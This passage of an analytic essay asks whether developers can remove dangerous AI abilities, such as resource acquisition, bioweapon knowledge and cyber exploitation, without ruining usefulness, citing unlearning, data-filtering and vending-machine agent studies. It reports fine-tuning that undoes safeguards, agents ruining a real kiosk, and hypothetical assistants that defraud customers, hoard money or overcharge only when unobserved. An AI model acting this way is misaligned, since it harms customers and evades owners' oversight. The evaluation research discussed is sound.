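Two equally capable models could score differently because only one was trained on business simulations, but there are other possible explanations. Andon Labs observes that the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at finding low prices by negotiating persistently or looking for better suppliers. A model could be excellent at mathematics and still accept the first price it is offered. Willingness may also affect the score, because an agent that refuses refunds keeps the money, although Andon Labs reports that the highest scorer, Astra, never lied. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that it is hard to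 tell from the final balance alone why an agent succeeded. It lists newer tests designed to trace gains and losses to particular actions, including some set in a single online shop.

Some evidence suggests that training for one purpose accidentally improves a model's ability to acquire resources. Kinniment and colleagues compared an early version of GPT-4 with the released version, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be more helpful and less harmful. The released version completed a few more of their tasks, though it had not been trained for them. They rightly present this only as a possible example, because the early version could also take in less text at a time, which is a handicap in a long task.

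This evidence supports a modest version of premise 2. A model must be able to follow a plan for a week to run a business, and general progress has largely given models that ability when the business is a vending machine. How much money a competent model makes depends on more specific habits, which a developer can change without making the model more intelligent.

### Outside the simulation

Vending-Bench 2 leaves out several of the nine steps. Andon Labs chooses the business and provides the machine, the location, the bank account and the email address. The agent buys drinks and resells them, so it doesn't have to make anything. The simulation generates the customers, and it includes no tax inspections or checks on who is behind the company.

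AI agents have done less well with real businesses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that by that month agents were running seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Their sales came to more than $14,000 before costs, and they could pay Andon Labs to help with ordering and restocking. In December 2025, two agents based on Claude took over a kiosk in the offices of the Wall Street Journal with a starting balance of $1,000. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that they bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. Newer models might do better, but these customers could talk to the agents and ask for things, which is harder to simulate than summer demand for cold drinks.

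In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a harder test still, AI systems think of their own business ideas and try to make a profit from real customers. Its page lists fifteen businesses using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All of them were losing money, with combined losses of $2,742. Ten had made no sales, and the other five had made twelve between them. These results suggest that finding an opportunity and attracting strangers is much harder than stocking a vending machine that people already walk past. They do not establish that the systems cannot earn a living, because new businesses often lose money at first and the list includes no human competitors for comparison.

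Tests can also make systems look less able than they are. Kinniment and colleagues warned that better tools or further training could make the same model a more capable agent, and the UK AI Security Institute says it may generally underestimate what models can do. A person can also give a system resources it would otherwise have to acquire. The owner of the lamp shop gives the assistant an existing bank account, supplier and customers on the first day. A fraudster with an existing company could do the same, and the assistant would then need only the skills current systems are best at.

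## Attempts to remove dangerous abilities and keep the rest

If premise 4 is right, removing a dangerous ability from a model should make it much worse at ordinary work. Researchers can test this, and the result is likely to depend on what they remove. Rare facts, such as the details of a particular pathogen, appear in few documents, and an assistant running a lamp shop would never need them. Specialised skills, such as finding flaws in software, overlap with those used in useful trades. Almost every job needs planning and persuasion in some form.

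Researchers have tried three ways to produce a model that lacks dangerous knowledge. They can train a finished model to lose the knowledge, leave the knowledge out of the training data, or confine it to parts of the network that they later delete. Teaching a model to refuse requests, or restricting who may use it, leaves the ability in place.

### Unlearning after training

Researchers need a way to measure dangerous knowledge before they can tell whether a model has lost it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The questions cost over $200,000 to write. A public exam on real weapons would help attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material or is closely related to it. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

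Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning. Later papers cite their work for a method called RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. As a language model reads, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers gave the model one prompt describing it as a novice in a subject such as bioterrorism and another describing it as an expert. Subtracting the expert activations from the novice ones gave them a direction that leads, roughly, from expertise to ignorance. They then trained the model to minimise

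total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss.

The forget loss is small when hazardous text shifts the activations in the novice direction. The retain loss, weighted by α, is small when ordinary Wikipedia text produces the same activations as before.

Li and colleagues tested the method on two models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 34 billion. In the table, MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics, and MT-Bench measures how well a model converses.

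| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |
| Yi-34B, before | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, after | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% | 7.11 |

Both models' scores on the hazardous questions fell almost to the level of guessing, while their MMLU scores fell by only 1.5 and 3.9 percentage points. The losses varied by subject, however. Zephyr kept most of its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which nurses and network administrators need. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

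They also tried three older methods on Zephyr, with worse results. One of them, LLMU, cut the MMLU score to 45.2% and the conversation score to 1.00, but the model still answered 59.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly. If researchers had only had LLMU, premise 4 would have looked well supported, so a failed removal may reflect a crude method rather than a connection between two abilities.

A successful removal can also mislead. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biosecurity questions, so a person who knew no biology but was good at exams could easily beat both unlearned models. This suggests that the method disrupts how a model handles such questions, as well as hiding the answers.

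The unlearning also proved easy to reverse. An attacker who has the model's weights can train it further, and according to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of such training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind. The unlearning held up better when Li and colleagues used an automated search for prompts that would draw out the removed knowledge. The search got an answer from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. But they tried this on only one question from each of two subjects.

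Newer unlearning research uses much the same set-up. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) both use the WMDP questions, MMLU and Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023. Their results may help compare methods, but they are poor evidence of how much unlearning would impair a system that can run a business for a year.

### Leaving the facts out

Developers can filter a dangerous subject out of the training data so that the model has nothing to unlearn. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Before training, a program searched for documents containing at least two terms, such as "pathogen", from a list. The strictest filter deleted all of these documents, about 8% of those in the main phase of training. A milder version sent some of them to a small classifier and kept those classified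 as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse on the biosecurity questions. When they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options, they did no better than chance. Yet O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in abilities unrelated to biology. Their tests included 53 of the MMLU subjects and two common-sense benchmarks, PIQA and HellaSwag. PIQA tests knowledge of how everyday objects behave, and HellaSwag tests the ability to predict what is likely to happen next in an everyday situation.

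These models were fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered one could answer half of the standard biosecurity questions. Multiple-choice tests also reveal little about whether a model can keep a long project going. The researchers warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

The filtered models' ignorance lasted much longer than the effects of unlearning usually do. O'Brien and colleagues trained these models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, in 10,000 steps. The models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with safeguards added after training. Training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those added safeguards but did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

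In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run it could cheaply run it for longer. They think finding enough good text to train on may be the bigger obstacle.

People can also get around the filter without training the model further. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore look up some of what it had never learned, although the researchers point out that a person could use the same search engine without the model. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, stopped the models from using the passages. But no model withstood further training combined with a supplied passage.

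For rare facts, then, premise 4 looks false, at least in models of this size. Filtering leaves intact the general ability to read a page and apply it. An assistant can likewise manage without having memorised a supplier's prices, because it can look them up.

Commercial developers filter training data too. O'Brien and colleagues listed several that have publicly said they remove harmful content, but found that none had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result.

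### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filters make many mistakes because dangerous text closely resembles harmless text on the same subject. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when O'Brien and colleagues' biology classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A less strict filter would delete less useful text but let more dangerous text through.

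Shilov and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, tried a method that tolerates such mistakes better. It works like this:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject.
2. Text that clearly belongs to that subject changes only the reserved part.
3. When the model trains on clearly harmless text, the developer switches the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
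4. Text of uncertain status trains the whole network as usual.
5. After training, the developer sets the weights in the reserved part to zero.

The method helps with labelling mistakes because a model tends to store new material in the same part as related material. In an experiment with stories in English and Spanish, Spanish text mostly changed the part of the model reserved for Spanish, even when the text was unlabelled.

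The researchers then trained a model on English Wikipedia and removed its biology knowledge. For any given level of general knowledge, it had less biology knowledge than models trained on filtered data. General learning was 6% slower. Restoring the lost biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million for a model treated with RMU. When the researchers instead filtered out only biology articles, it took 85 million. A stricter filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, raised this to 92 million, so removing the extra articles added little protection.

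This supports the view that developers can separate a body of knowledge from the rest of a model with modest drawbacks. But the model had only 254 million weights, about one twenty-seventh as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. In the language experiment, less knowledge of Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. That trend is encouraging, but commercial systems are far larger. Shilov and colleagues also removed all biology, which is easier than removing only the dangerous parts but leaves a model that can't help with biology homework.

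### What correlations can and cannot show

Researchers can also compare many models without altering any of them. If the models that do best in general also know the most about weapons, the two abilities might seem inseparable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a way to measure such links. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the scores on twelve tests of general ability, including PIQA and HellaSwag, into a single number. They weighted the tests so that this number captured as much of the variation between models as possible, and it captured 70.8%.

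They then compared each model's place in this ranking with its place on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation, which equals 1 if two rankings match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For example, if four models finish in the same order on both tests except that the top two swap places, two models are each off by one place, and the correlation is 1 − 6 × (1² + 1²) / (4 × (4² − 1)), or 0.8.

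Ren and colleagues found that general tests correlate with one another at 0.675 on average. MT-Bench, which developers often treat as a measure of alignment with human preferences, correlates with general ability at 0.787. Ren and colleagues conclude that the risk of models helping with weapons also rises with general ability, much as Shevlane and colleagues had expected of dangerous capabilities.

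A correlation of this sort may only mean that the two abilities have a common cause. Training a larger model on more text usually makes it better at law, cookery and virology together. Common-sense physics and school mathematics also improve together, though they are different skills. Developers may still be able to remove one of two correlated abilities and keep the other.

In Li and colleagues' results, Yi-34B beat Zephyr-7B on both MMLU and the biosecurity questions before unlearning, as the correlation would predict. After unlearning, Yi-34B still scored 10.5 points higher on MMLU than Zephyr without unlearning, but 34.6 points lower on biosecurity. The correlation describes what happens when developers improve models in the usual way. It therefore gives good reason to expect more dangerous knowledge in a more capable model if the developer does nothing about it, but it is weak evidence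 about what would happen if the developer tried to remove that knowledge.

### Finding and exploiting software flaws

Cyber ability is harder to remove than biological ability because it is largely skill. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and exploit them when a user told it to. Exploiting a flaw means using it to make a computer do something it should not. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model independently, judged it a step up from earlier ones, and saw it carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks.

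Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have" these abilities. They attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws. If so, a developer could give a model a dangerous skill just by making it a better programmer. This is the company's own explanation, not the result of an experiment that isolated the cause. A model can also learn a lot about hacking from ordinary training data without anyone intending to teach it.

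Repairing software and attacking it require much of the same knowledge. The model found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When another computer reported which pieces of data it had received, OpenBSD checked the end of the reported range but not the start. Someone who understands this flaw knows both what check to add and what sort of message might crash the machine. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme for using the model to protect important software, it said that the abilities that make AI dangerous in the wrong hands also make it invaluable for fixing flaws.

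But attack and defense do not require exactly the same abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that an attacker must both find a weakness and develop an exploit for it. A defender often only needs to find the weakness and fix it. Carlini and colleagues report that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. It succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same test. But even Mythos Preview could not develop a working exploit for a flaw it found in one program for running virtual machines.

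Opus 4.6 is evidence that a model can be useful for repairs without being much use for attacks. The jump to Mythos Preview suggests that as models improve, they may become useful for attacks too, even without deliberate effort, so a developer who wants to prevent this has to work at it.

Anthropic tried this soon afterwards with Opus 4.7. In its announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, the company says the model has less advanced cyber abilities than Mythos Preview and describes experimenting during training with "efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". The model improved in other ways. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that accuracy on a test of office documents rose from 57.1% with Opus 4.6 to 80.6% with Opus 4.7. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, reads Anthropic's safety report as showing that the new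 model was ahead of Opus 4.6 overall but similar to it in cyber ability.

This is the pattern one would hope to see if selective reduction worked, but it might also appear if the reduction did nothing and Anthropic had improved other skills more. To measure what the model lost, the company would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without the reduction. It would also have to test repair and exploitation separately, since a model equally bad at both would be safer but no help to defenders. Comparisons with older models cannot establish how much ability was lost or whether the loss was limited to exploitation.

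Cyber ability did not stay level for long either. Anthropic says in its safety report on the next model, Opus 4.8, that without safeguards the model was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests, though still well behind Mythos Preview. With safeguards it performed about as well as Opus 4.7, but the safeguards restrict the ability without removing it.

The evidence for premise 4 is mixed for specialised skills. Li and colleagues reduced two models' accuracy on cybersecurity questions almost to chance, but they tested knowledge rather than the ability to break into systems, and the models also lost some harmless knowledge of computer security. Mythos Preview suggests that a developer who removed a model's skill at cyberattacks might have to remove it again from each new model that was better at programming.

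### Planning, persuasion and getting resources

None of these experiments tried to remove planning, persuasion or the ability to acquire resources. All three methods would be hard to apply to these abilities, because they begin by identifying the text or subject to forget. Virology and Spanish have distinctive vocabularies, but persuasion appears in texts as different as advertisements, love letters and court judgments. O'Brien and colleagues' filter for "pathogen" removed about 8% of their documents. A filter for any text in which somebody wants something and works out how to get it would leave very little to train on.

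O'Brien and colleagues give another reason for doubt. When other researchers filtered toxic and other harmful text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require such knowledge. They did not test planning or persuasion. But a model can learn both from almost any large collection of text, so if their explanation is right, filtering would probably fail there too. For widely shared skills, premise 4 is plausible but largely untested.

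Most of the abilities the lamp shop's assistant needs to get money, servers and help are among these shared skills. Even if a developer somehow deleted everything the model knew about renting servers, the assistant could still read the hosting company's instructions, just as the filtered models read the passages they were given. To prevent that, the developer would have to stop it from following instructions about prices and payments, and then it could not restock the shop.

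Some parts of resource acquisition may be easier to remove. The best models of 2025 struggled to copy themselves onto new machines, and an AI shop assistant has no use for that skill. A developer could try to keep later models weak at it. If that worked, an assistant could still buy servers for its owner but could not copy itself onto them.

Models with similar general ability can also earn different amounts, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did in the vending-machine test. That counts against a strict version of premise 4, in which earning power and general ability always rise and fall together. But Fable 5.1, which earned less, still made a large profit, so it is not an example of a capable model that cannot acquire resources. A direct test would be to try to remove one model's ability to earn, then measure both its profits and its performance on long tasks that involve no money.

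## Having an ability and being inclined to use it

If developers cannot remove an assistant's ability to get money without ruining it as a shopkeeper, its owner has to rely on what it is inclined to do with that ability. The exact difference between ability and inclination then matters. Philosophers have discussed this difference since antiquity, mostly with people in mind.

### Good guards and good thieves

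Early in Plato's *Republic*, justice is defined as telling the truth and returning what one has borrowed. Socrates objects that nobody should return weapons to a friend who has gone mad since lending them. Polemarchus tries to improve the definition and ends up defending the idea that justice is useful for keeping other people's money safe.

Socrates replies that a boxer who is good at landing punches is also good at blocking them. Someone who knows how to ward off a disease also knows how to spread it unnoticed, and someone who is good at guarding an army is also good at stealing the enemy's plans. Socrates concludes that if the just man is good at guarding money, he is also good at stealing it, and so turns out to be a kind of thief.

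This conclusion is absurd, and it comes from treating honesty as a skill. A treasurer is honest because of how he tends to use his knowledge of locks and ledgers, which would serve a thief equally well.

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle distinguished rational powers, which can each produce contrary results, from powers that can produce only one. Fire can heat things but cannot cool them, while a doctor who understands what keeps a patient healthy also understands what would make the patient ill. The doctor cannot make the same patient healthy and ill at once, so something besides medical knowledge must determine which the doctor does. Aristotle said it was desire or choice.

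These arguments support premise 3, that the same ability serves harmful and harmless ends. The lamp shop's assistant is more like the doctor than the fire. If it can detect fake customer reviews and warn its owner about them, it could probably write a convincing one. But being good at preventing harm does not always mean being equally good at causing it. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was far better at repairing software flaws than at exploiting them.

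In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished capacities from tendencies by what each entitles us to expect. If a dog can howl at the moon, we can't rule out that it will, but if it tends to, we should expect it. A tendency therefore implies a capacity, but not the reverse. Likewise, an evaluator who finds that a model can write a convincing fake invoice can't rule out that it will, but needs other evidence to know whether to expect it.

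### What counts as trying

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, gives the definition of ability used so far. This definition is a conditional analysis because it depends on what would happen if the system tried.

Harding and Sharadin count a language model as trying to do a task if that is the best explanation of its output, which does not require the model to have a will. A good explanation also predicts what the model would have done if things had been slightly different, so their test is whether the output changes when the task changes but stays the same when only the wording does.

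Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question uses the word "plus" instead. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything would fail the first check, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add. A model whose answers are always one too low could pass both checks, because it is trying to add even though it gets the answer wrong.

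Their full definition is that a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which its attempts reliably succeed. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and any instructions that the company inserts before the user's first message. An evaluator can apply the definition like this:

1. Write many versions of the task.
2. Give them to the model under several sets of conditions.
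3. Discard every output that is not an attempt at the task.
4. Check whether the remaining outputs reliably succeed under at least one set of conditions.

For example, an evaluator asks the shop's assistant for 100 false advertisements. The assistant refuses 90 times and writes ten, of which nine would fool a customer. It succeeded on 9% of the requests but 90% of its attempts, so it can probably write false advertisements, though ten attempts are too few to be sure. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about any ability that a model tries to use on only a narrow range of tasks.

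Failed attempts do not prove inability either. In one example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries but may get it wrong in a badly lit room. An unsuitable prompt can likewise make a language model fail at a task it is able to do, and asking the model to reason step by step often improves its performance.

Success on a test can also be misleading. If Kevin has memorised which vases in the test are forgeries, he will get full marks but still be unable to spot forgeries at an auction. Similarly, someone can score 46% on the biosecurity questions without understanding them, by always choosing the longest answer. An evaluator could detect this by lengthening the wrong answers.

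### Objections to the conditional analysis

The simplest conditional analysis of ability holds that a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she intended to. *Agents' Abilities* (Jaster 2020) sets out the standard objections to this version, and many philosophers doubt that any conditional analysis can work, even for people.

A swimmer with a cramp would fail if she tried to swim, but she has not lost her ability. Philosophers say the cramp "masks" it. An obvious response is to add "provided that nothing interferes" to the claim that having an ability means succeeding if you try. Jaster replies that this makes the claim trivial, because anyone does anything as long as nothing prevents it.

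Harding and Sharadin's version handles masks better, because it requires only one set of conditions in which attempts succeed. But someone could choose those conditions unfairly. If the prompt contained the answer, for example, almost any model could succeed by repeating it. Harding and Sharadin exclude such cases because, they argue, the model is then copying the answer rather than trying to do the task.

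The simple analysis can also miss differences in degree of ability. Jaster imagines two weather forecasters, one right 99% of the time and the other 55%. On a day when both would get the forecast right, the simple analysis counts them as equally able. Testing attempts across many versions of a task, as Harding and Sharadin propose, would reveal the difference.

The simple analysis can fail for people who cannot form the intention at all. A patient in a coma cannot raise her arm, but the analysis implies that she can. She would have to be awake to intend to raise it, and if she were awake and intended to, her arm would go up. Jaster gives the similar example of a brainwashed cult member who could easily leave if only she could want to.

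Harding and Sharadin discuss a hypothetical model with the same problem. Its training has worked so well that no prompt can get it to try to produce hate speech. They think we would want to say that it has lost the ability, even though it might succeed if it tried. They suggest a fix that other philosophers have proposed for accounts of human abilities. A model has an ability only if some action is practically available to it, meaning roughly that it is likely enough to take that action, and trying to take the action typically leads to the result.

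For safety purposes, whether a model counts as having an ability should depend on who has access to it. If no prompt can make a model produce hate speech, a customer who can only send it messages will never get any, but someone who steals its weights can train it further until it does. Evaluators can avoid arguing about the word "ability" by stating what they allow to vary, such as only the prompts, or the weights as well.

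### How the two combine

We can describe inclination in terms of attempts too, as how often a system tries when it has the opportunity. If we ignore accidental successes, then for any given conditions:

chance of the act = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds.

Suppose two AI shop assistants each have 1,000 opportunities to defraud a customer. The skilled one attempts fraud 1% of the time and succeeds in 90% of its attempts. The clumsy one attempts fraud 90% of the time and succeeds in 1% of its attempts. Each commits about nine frauds, so an owner who counted only the frauds would think them equally dangerous. But if an upgrade raised the clumsy assistant's success rate to 90%, it would commit about 810 frauds. The skilled assistant already succeeds that often, so it would become much more dangerous only if it became more inclined to attempt fraud.

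The clumsy assistant also shows that "inclination" is broader here than Ryle's "tendency". A system that always fails at fraud has no tendency, in Ryle's sense, to commit it, but it may well often try, and that counts as an inclination here.

An inclination is a rate, so evaluators have to measure it in conditions like those in which people will use the system. To find out how often a model will do something in practice, Harding and Sharadin recommend measuring its propensity to try.

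### Measuring ability and inclination

People who design exams often model ability with a curve. The chance that someone answers a question correctly is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how steeply the curve rises. The chance of success always increases with ability. If a = 1 and b = 2, it is 12% for a person with an ability of 0, 50% for an ability of 2, and 88% for an ability of 4.

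More of an inclination does not always help. A shop assistant that is too afraid of risk will order too few lamps for December, while a reckless one will fill the warehouse with lamps that nobody buys. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore model success as likely within a band, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u. They multiply a curve that rises around l by one that falls around u:

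P = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)².

In this formula, θ is the strength of the inclination, r is half the width of the band, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, which makes the curves steeper when the band is narrow. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes success certain in the middle of the band, however narrow the band is.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues explain why this is needed with a choice between a red pot and a blue pot of money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, a model can like red quite a lot and still choose correctly. The band of preferences that allow the correct choice is narrower in the first case, but a model with no preference should choose correctly in both.

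For a band from −2 to 4 with a = 1, r is 3 and a′ is about 1.40. The divisor σ(a′r)² is about 0.97.

| Inclination θ | Rising curve | Falling curve | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (middle of the band) | 0.985 | 0.985 | 1 |
| −2 (lower limit) | 0.5 | 1.00 | about 0.52 |
| −4 (outside the band) | 0.058 | 1.00 | about 0.06 |

The curve is symmetrical, so inclinations of 4 and 6 also give about 0.52 and 0.06.

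If too much of an inclination never does harm, the upper limit becomes infinite and the formula becomes the one for ability. An inclination to cheat customers has no lower limit, because an honest shop always does better with less of it. A peak in the middle is typical of many inclinations, but these exceptions mean it cannot define an inclination.

### What the experiments found

To test the model, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote 1,412 multiple-choice questions about four traits: a preference for red or blue, aversion to risk, extraversion, and readiness to give opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. They kept the questions easy so that wrong answers would reflect the trait rather than a lack of ability.

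In one question, a researcher can choose $500 for certain, $400 for certain, or a 75.2% chance of $515. The gamble is worth about $387 on average, so the sensible choice is the $500. GPT-4.1, which estimated the bands, judged that a model anywhere from −1 to +3 on the risk-aversion scale would choose the $500.

The researchers instructed twelve language models to adopt each trait at seven levels, from −3 to +3. They estimated each model's θ by finding the value that made its pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and trait, the estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instructed levels. Extraversion was the main exception, with only four models reaching that correlation.

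Some of the estimates are hard to believe. Llama 3.2, a small model, scored −2.79 for risk aversion without any instruction, which is very risk-seeking. When told to prefer risk unconditionally, it scored −0.27, which is much less risk-seeking. Either the model misunderstood the instruction or the method measured its risk aversion badly.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether information about inclinations helps predict what models do. They used 360 questions with accompanying text. For half of them, the text did not contain the answer, and the correct response was to say so. For each model, they trained a program to predict which questions the model would get right, using ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 abilities. They then added ratings for one or all of the four traits.

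The researchers scored the predictions by the chance that the program ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. Ability ratings alone scored between 0.67 and 0.69 on average, depending on how the researchers had instructed the models. Adding the rating for unfounded pronouncements raised each average by almost 0.02, or about two more correctly ordered pairs in every hundred.

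The benefit was less consistent on six existing tests, including the SAT and the LSAT, the American entrance exams for college and law school. Adding traits made no significant difference when the program had trained on questions from the same tests. When it had to predict results on a test it had not seen, adding traits raised the score by 0.019, and predictions improved for ten of the twelve models.

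According to the paper's abstract, combining inclinations with abilities predicts better than using either separately. The experiments support this only for the comparison with abilities alone, because the researchers did not report predictions from inclinations alone. The program also used ratings of the questions rather than measurements of the models' own traits, so the results show only indirectly that a model's inclinations help to predict its behaviour.

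Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect inclinations to matter more, relative to abilities, in long tasks and social settings, but they tested neither. Running a shop is a long task that involves dealing with other people. None of the four traits they studied closely resembles a willingness to commit fraud, so the study is better evidence that researchers can measure inclinations in general than that they can measure dangerous ones.

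### Inclination and aspiration

An inclination may appear in only one kind of situation, whereas an aspiration is a lasting aim that guides a system's behaviour across many kinds. Three equally capable shop assistants illustrate the three meanings of "self-directed". The clerk raises money only when the owner instructs it to, the manager raises money whenever a task requires it, and the saver keeps a reserve from one task to the next.

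In the first month the manager and the saver may behave the same way, since both hold back £300 for the next batch of lamps. The owner then moves them to answering customers' emails, which requires no spending. The manager hands over the £300, while the saver keeps it and starts looking for paid work on the side. All three assistants have inclinations about money, but only the saver's behaviour suggests an aspiration.

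Persistence alone doesn't prove that a system has an aim. A simple bookkeeping program might move 5% of every payment into a savings account for years, and nobody would think it had one. Harding and Sharadin's test for trying could help, although they apply it to single outputs. If the saver is trying to build a reserve, it should look for another account when the bank closes the one it uses, and perhaps stop saving once it has enough. It should save the same way if only the shop's name changes.

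An aspiration can be harmless, for instance if an owner with several shops has asked for a permanent emergency fund. A harmful inclination can also exist without an aspiration. An assistant that overcharges customers who don't check their bills may have no further aim. In that case, the owner can learn little from its billing about how it would behave when renting servers. But if it overcharges because it wants to accumulate money, the owner should expect trouble with servers, contractors and everything else that involves money.

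### Four awkward cases

We can distinguish a model's abilities from its inclinations even when its behaviour changes with its training or instructions, as long as we always state the conditions in which it has a given inclination.

Developers often train a model to refuse by having people compare its answers and rewarding it for the kind they prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that for most abilities this makes the model try less often but doesn't make it do worse when it tries. They point out that such training changes the model relatively little, and that clever prompts or a small amount of further training can undo its effect. A filter that blocks harmful answers leaves the model unchanged, so even if the filter worked perfectly, the model would keep the ability, though the model and filter together would lack it.

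Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights, so they count a model retrained to comply as a new model. The new model's success is therefore only indirect evidence of what the old one could do. But it is good evidence if the retraining was slight compared with the original training, because so little training is unlikely to have created the ability. They suggest that the amount of retraining needed could measure how hard an ability is to bring out.

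By that measure, unlearning mostly hides knowledge, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models seem to have lacked it. But we can't infer a retrained model's inclinations from the original's. If the original refused 99% of requests for help with fraud, that is no reason to expect the same from a copy trained to comply.

Suppose a user tells the assistant to play a crooked shopkeeper, and it starts inventing customer reviews. Similarly, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instructed models to be reckless or timid, and most of the models complied. The assistant's inclination to invent reviews is weak without the instruction and strong with it, whether we attribute the dishonesty to the model or to the character. It also has an inclination to accept such roles, which evaluators can measure separately. Whatever character the model is playing, a fake review in a short story harms nobody, but one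 on the shop's real website deceives customers, and this is misuse if the user wanted that result.

**An inclination that appears only in rare conditions.** Suppose an assistant overcharges only when an order is worth more than £1,000 and its owner has been out of contact for a week. If one order in 10,000 meets both conditions, an evaluator who tests 1,000 orders at random has about a 90% chance of missing the behaviour. The assistant overcharges on 0.01% of orders overall, but on 100% of those that meet the conditions. Such orders may also be much more common in use than in testing, for example if the owner takes a long holiday every August. A measured rate of harmful choices therefore means little without a description of the conditions in which researchers measured it.

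### The four combinations

An assistant can have the ability to run a convincing fake shop, the inclination to do so, both, or neither. Ability and inclination come in degrees, and gaining one might affect the other, but the four extreme cases call for different precautions.

| Ability to run a fake shop | Inclination to run one | What an honest owner would see | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | A good shopkeeper | Someone instructs or retrains it to commit fraud |
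| High | High | Possibly a good shopkeeper, until it has an opportunity to cheat | It defrauds customers even if its owner is honest, so the owner must limit its access and check its work |
| Low | Low | Probably a poor shopkeeper, since honest trade needs most of the same skills | Honest mistakes |
| Low | High | Clumsy attempts at fraud, which are fairly easy to notice | An upgrade gives it the skill it lacks |

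## Whether competence brings inclinations with it

Some people doubt that a developer can make a system more able without also changing its inclinations. Some of them are hopeful, expecting that a system with enough common sense will understand what people want and therefore won't harm them. Others are worried because they expect a system that is good enough at long tasks to start wanting things, which may not be the things its owner wants.

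### Understanding a rule and keeping it

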